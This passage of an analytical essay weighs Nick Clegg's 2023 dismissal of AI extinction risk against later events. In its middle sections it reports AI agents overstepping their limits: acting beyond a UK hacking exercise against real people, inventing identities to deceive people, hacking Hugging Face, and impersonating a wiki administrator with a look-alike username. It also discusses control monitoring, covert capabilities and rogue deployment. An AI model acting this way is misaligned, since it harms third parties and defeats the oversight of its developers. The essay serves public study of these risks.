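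Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to 2025, after it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (Bloomberg, 2026) described this as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. For a few months, Meta was unwilling to share its best work with the public.

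Meta partly reversed this in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), the company released a new open model and promised more, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to such models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model can run on Apple desktop computers, where Meta could not monitor it.

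Meta said that it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework (Chen 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The extra training has the same weakness as Llama 2's safety training, so more depends on whether Meta set the thresholds correctly. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta was keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, and that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons.

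## Had warnings of existential risk run ahead of the technology?

Clegg used the weakness of the 2023 models both to defend the release of Llama 2 and to play down talk of human extinction. The argument worked better as a defence of the release, because Llama 2's weakness limited the harm anyone could do with it, while most of the warnings concerned systems that companies had not yet built.

### What the warnings said

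The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people.

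A second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no date and makes no claim about any existing model, so a person could agree with everything Clegg said about Llama 2 and still sign it.

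The March letter is more vulnerable to his criticism. Its signatories claimed that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and an immediate pause makes sense only if the danger might be close. But they asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Llama 2 was much less powerful than that, so the pause would not have stopped Meta from training or releasing it.

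On 18 July, the day Meta released Llama 2, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter signed by more than 1,300 experts that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, told the BBC that the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". The March letter had more than 30,000 signatures by then, but neither list was a representative sample of experts, so the totals show very little about expert opinion as a whole.

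Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" in a BBC interview in June. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made jets very reliable, he argued, and people would not build an AI system that turned out to be unsafe.

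The comparison with jets is good on one point, since it is hard to design safeguards for a machine when nobody knows how it will work. But engineers learned much of what they know about jets from crashes, and the people who signed the May statement feared an accident too large to learn from. LeCun's reassurance also holds only if a company recognises the danger in advance and its competitors hold back too.

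### The "foothills" argument

Clegg was more cautious than LeCun. In the radio interview and the previous week's Financial Times article, he argued that the existential warnings were about models that did not exist. He said developers were still "in the foothills" and had time to put guardrails in place, but that a different response might be needed "if and when" more dangerous advances became plausible. National Technology News noted that he wanted readers to distinguish what the models were from what they might become.

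A warning is premature if dangerous systems will take comfortably longer to arrive than it will take to develop safeguards that work on them. The weakness of today's models is little help in predicting when dangerous systems will arrive unless one also knows how fast the models are improving, and it is no help in predicting how long the safeguards will take.

Clegg had told NPR that he did not know whether superintelligent models were 24 months or 24 years away. Waiting was sensible if they were 24 years away, because rules written in 2023 might have suited the wrong technology and favoured companies rich enough to comply with them. But work had to start at once if they were 24 months away, so someone who cannot tell which is true has no good grounds for saying that there is time.

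Clegg's "if and when" is also incomplete, because he did not say what evidence would make the advances plausible or who would judge it. A company that waits until everybody agrees that they are plausible may have to develop safeguards after building the system.

### Agents in 2026

In 2023, Clegg described a hypothetical system with autonomy and agency, both of which Llama 2 lacked. By the summer of 2026, developers were investigating AI agents that had gone well beyond their instructions.

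In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In July an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the hack surprised officials, and that OpenAI said on 18 August it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

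In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) recounts another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They imitated the site's administrator, once by registering a username with a Cyrillic letter that looks almost exactly like a Latin "e". OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

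Moody nevertheless objects to the word "rogue", which he thinks treats software as a person and obscures the real problems. The conditions of the British test support some of his caution. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. This explains how the model could reach real people, but not why, as Moody describes, agents in the test invented human identities and used them to trick people when the target was a simulated network.

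None of this amounts to superintelligence, and the agents in both the British and wiki cases were working on tasks set by people. But the models had far more autonomy than Clegg attributed to those of 2023, and the incidents happened much closer to 24 months after his interview than to 24 years.

They also changed the subject of the argument. In 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, senators had mostly heard forecasts. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

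Three years after the interview, the safeguards were still not ready. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) called the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent", to put it generously. She wrote that researchers had no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies published alignment test results, but it was hard to tell whether training had merely taught the models to do well on those tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and some researchers and industry leaders wanted all AI development to slow down soon.

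### Low risk because of limited ability

Clegg's form of argument, that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, now appears in formal risk assessments of far stronger models.

Anthropic publishes estimates of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that such behaviour would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's argument, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

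Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

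Clegg's reasoning was respectable, since METR's researchers also accept that a weak model can be safe even if nobody knows how to control a strong one. But while Clegg found the models' weakness reassuring, METR's researchers worried that safety depended so much on it, because developers are working hard to make models stronger.

The argument also depends on someone establishing how capable a model is, which has become difficult. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was getting harder. In 2023, Meta's test scores clearly showed that Llama 2 was poor at mathematics and programming. Evaluators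 of the strongest models no longer have such an easy way to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

METR's October review is limited evidence because METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much better access for its next assessment, about AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low there too, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check either conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to avoid helping other developers.

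### What has not happened

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the May statement described. Developers ignored the call for a pause, trained many models stronger than GPT-4 and released them to the public. The harm has been of familiar kinds, namely fraud, abuse and hacking. Anyone who expected the generation of models after GPT-4 to cause disaster was wrong.

The strongest models in 2026 still had weaknesses that left them a long way from being able to outwit humanity. METR judged in June that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks at the frontier of AI. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

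Not everyone who is worried thinks that today's models are malign. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, over those of a median human, but he remained very worried about later systems. He wrote this before the incidents of 2026, but it shows how much of the case for alarm is still about the future, as it was when Clegg objected to it.

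LeCun's turbojet comparison has also gained some support. Researchers learned much about how agents misbehave by watching real ones, which they could hardly have done in 2023. A six-month pause starting that spring would have ended about three years before the agent incidents, and it is hard to see how the laboratories could have used it to prevent them.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence against the May statement, because its signatories gave no date and many expected the danger to come later. Early concern also had some practical results. The British government called the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit largely because of such warnings, and announced its institute for testing AI there. The institute was useful for discovering how Mythos 5 behaved, although its own test exposed real people to the model. The March signatories probably asked for their pause too early, but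 treating extinction as a serious risk in 2023 was not premature, given how little time there turned out to be for work on safeguards.

### Meta changes its aim

Clegg told Axios in July 2023 that Meta was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. Six months later, on 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and, if it could do so responsibly, to release it openly. He said that by the end of the year the company would have about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the standard for training large models.

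Wendy Hall, whose nuclear comparison Clegg had called hyperbole, told the Guardian that the thought of open AGI arriving before anyone had worked out how to regulate it was "really very scary". She had a stronger case than in July, when Clegg had answered her by pointing to how little Llama 2 could do. Now the head of his own company was proposing to publish the kind of system that Clegg had said Meta was not building.

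In 2025, after Clegg had left, Meta gathered its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish. Early the next year Meta joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot exercise that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covered "rogue deployment", the danger that AI agents inside these companies might operate without their developers' permission.

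Clegg's remark that the warnings were about systems nobody had built became less reassuring soon afterwards, when his own employer set out to build them. Still, an executive's ambition to build superintelligence is poor evidence that it is near, particularly when he is trying to recruit researchers and justify enormous spending.

### Clegg's views since 2023

Clegg became more dismissive before the Bletchley summit. Fortune reported that at an event in London he compared fears about AI with earlier "moral panics" over radio, the bicycle, video games and the internet. He also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would by then have put every truck driver out of work, when America had a shortage of drivers.

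The forecast about driverless trucks is a better argument than the fears about bicycles and video games, because it was about AI and was far too early. Bicycles and video games turned out to be mostly harmless, but people have also worried about things that proved dangerous, so we can't infer anything about AI from those cases. Forecasters can also expect progress too late, and anyone who had judged the progress of language models by that of self-driving trucks would have been badly surprised by the results of 2026.

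Clegg left Meta in January 2025 but kept his doubts. That September, according to Master Investor's *Nick Clegg* (2025), he explained on a podcast why he was sceptical of the current hype. In *Nick Clegg urges Britain to rediscover optimism*, he criticised the idea that America could win a race with China outright, saying AI was "too versatile and too dispersed to deliver a single knockout blow".

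Clegg echoed his 2023 remark in an interview with WIRED in March 2026, calling AI "very versatile and very stupid". He distrusted the hype of both enthusiasts and doomsayers and found the idea of superintelligence "hand-wavy". His main worry was the concentration of power in a few companies, and he still favoured open-source models as a remedy.

In calling AI "versatile", Clegg conceded something he had left out in 2023, when he compared the models to auto-fill. "Very stupid" is harder to defend than "quite stupid" had been, because he was now talking about AI in general, whose best systems were far ahead of Llama 2. He had a point about "superintelligence", a word people often use without saying what the system would be able to do. But an agent can hack a company without meeting any definition of superintelligence, as OpenAI's did four months later. In October, after the incidents, Clegg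 still called technology leaders' warnings "apocalyptic hyperbole". He had also said that AI laboratories could not keep marking their own homework, and the evidence supports him on this, since Anthropic could veto one of METR's reviews and redact the other two.

### Who stood to gain?

In 2023 Clegg worked for Meta, which wanted to publish its models without new restrictions, so the claim that they were harmless suited the company. He still had a commercial interest in AI after he left. Dunn (2026), in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, reported that he had joined the boards of Nscale and Efekta, an AI education company, and was "delighted" at the prospect of AI teaching millions of children. Both companies could suffer if governments slowed AI down.

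The companies that gave the warnings also had commercial interests. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Strict rules would cost a small developer proportionately more than OpenAI or Google. Describing a model as dangerously powerful can also help advertise it.

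Such a charge is hard to settle, as Anthropic's case illustrates. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin pointed out that the company warns about AI while making deals for $500 billion of computing, spending heavily to speed up AI research and circulating a draft law that would override parts of stronger state laws. The company had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration".

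Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for a Californian safety law and its strong safeguards against biological misuse. He accepted that the company could have handled some matters better, such as the letter, but argued that a company has far more influence on safety if its models are among the best. He may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to sell the best models would make the same argument.

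Commercial motives cannot explain the warnings as a whole. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio worked at a university. Commercial motives also cannot explain away METR's judgement that the risk was low. That judgement suited Anthropic, but METR attached criticisms that did not suit the company. When OpenAI slowed its own development in August 2026, it gave up time in a race with its competitors, which is better evidence that it was worried than its chief executive's signature in 2023.
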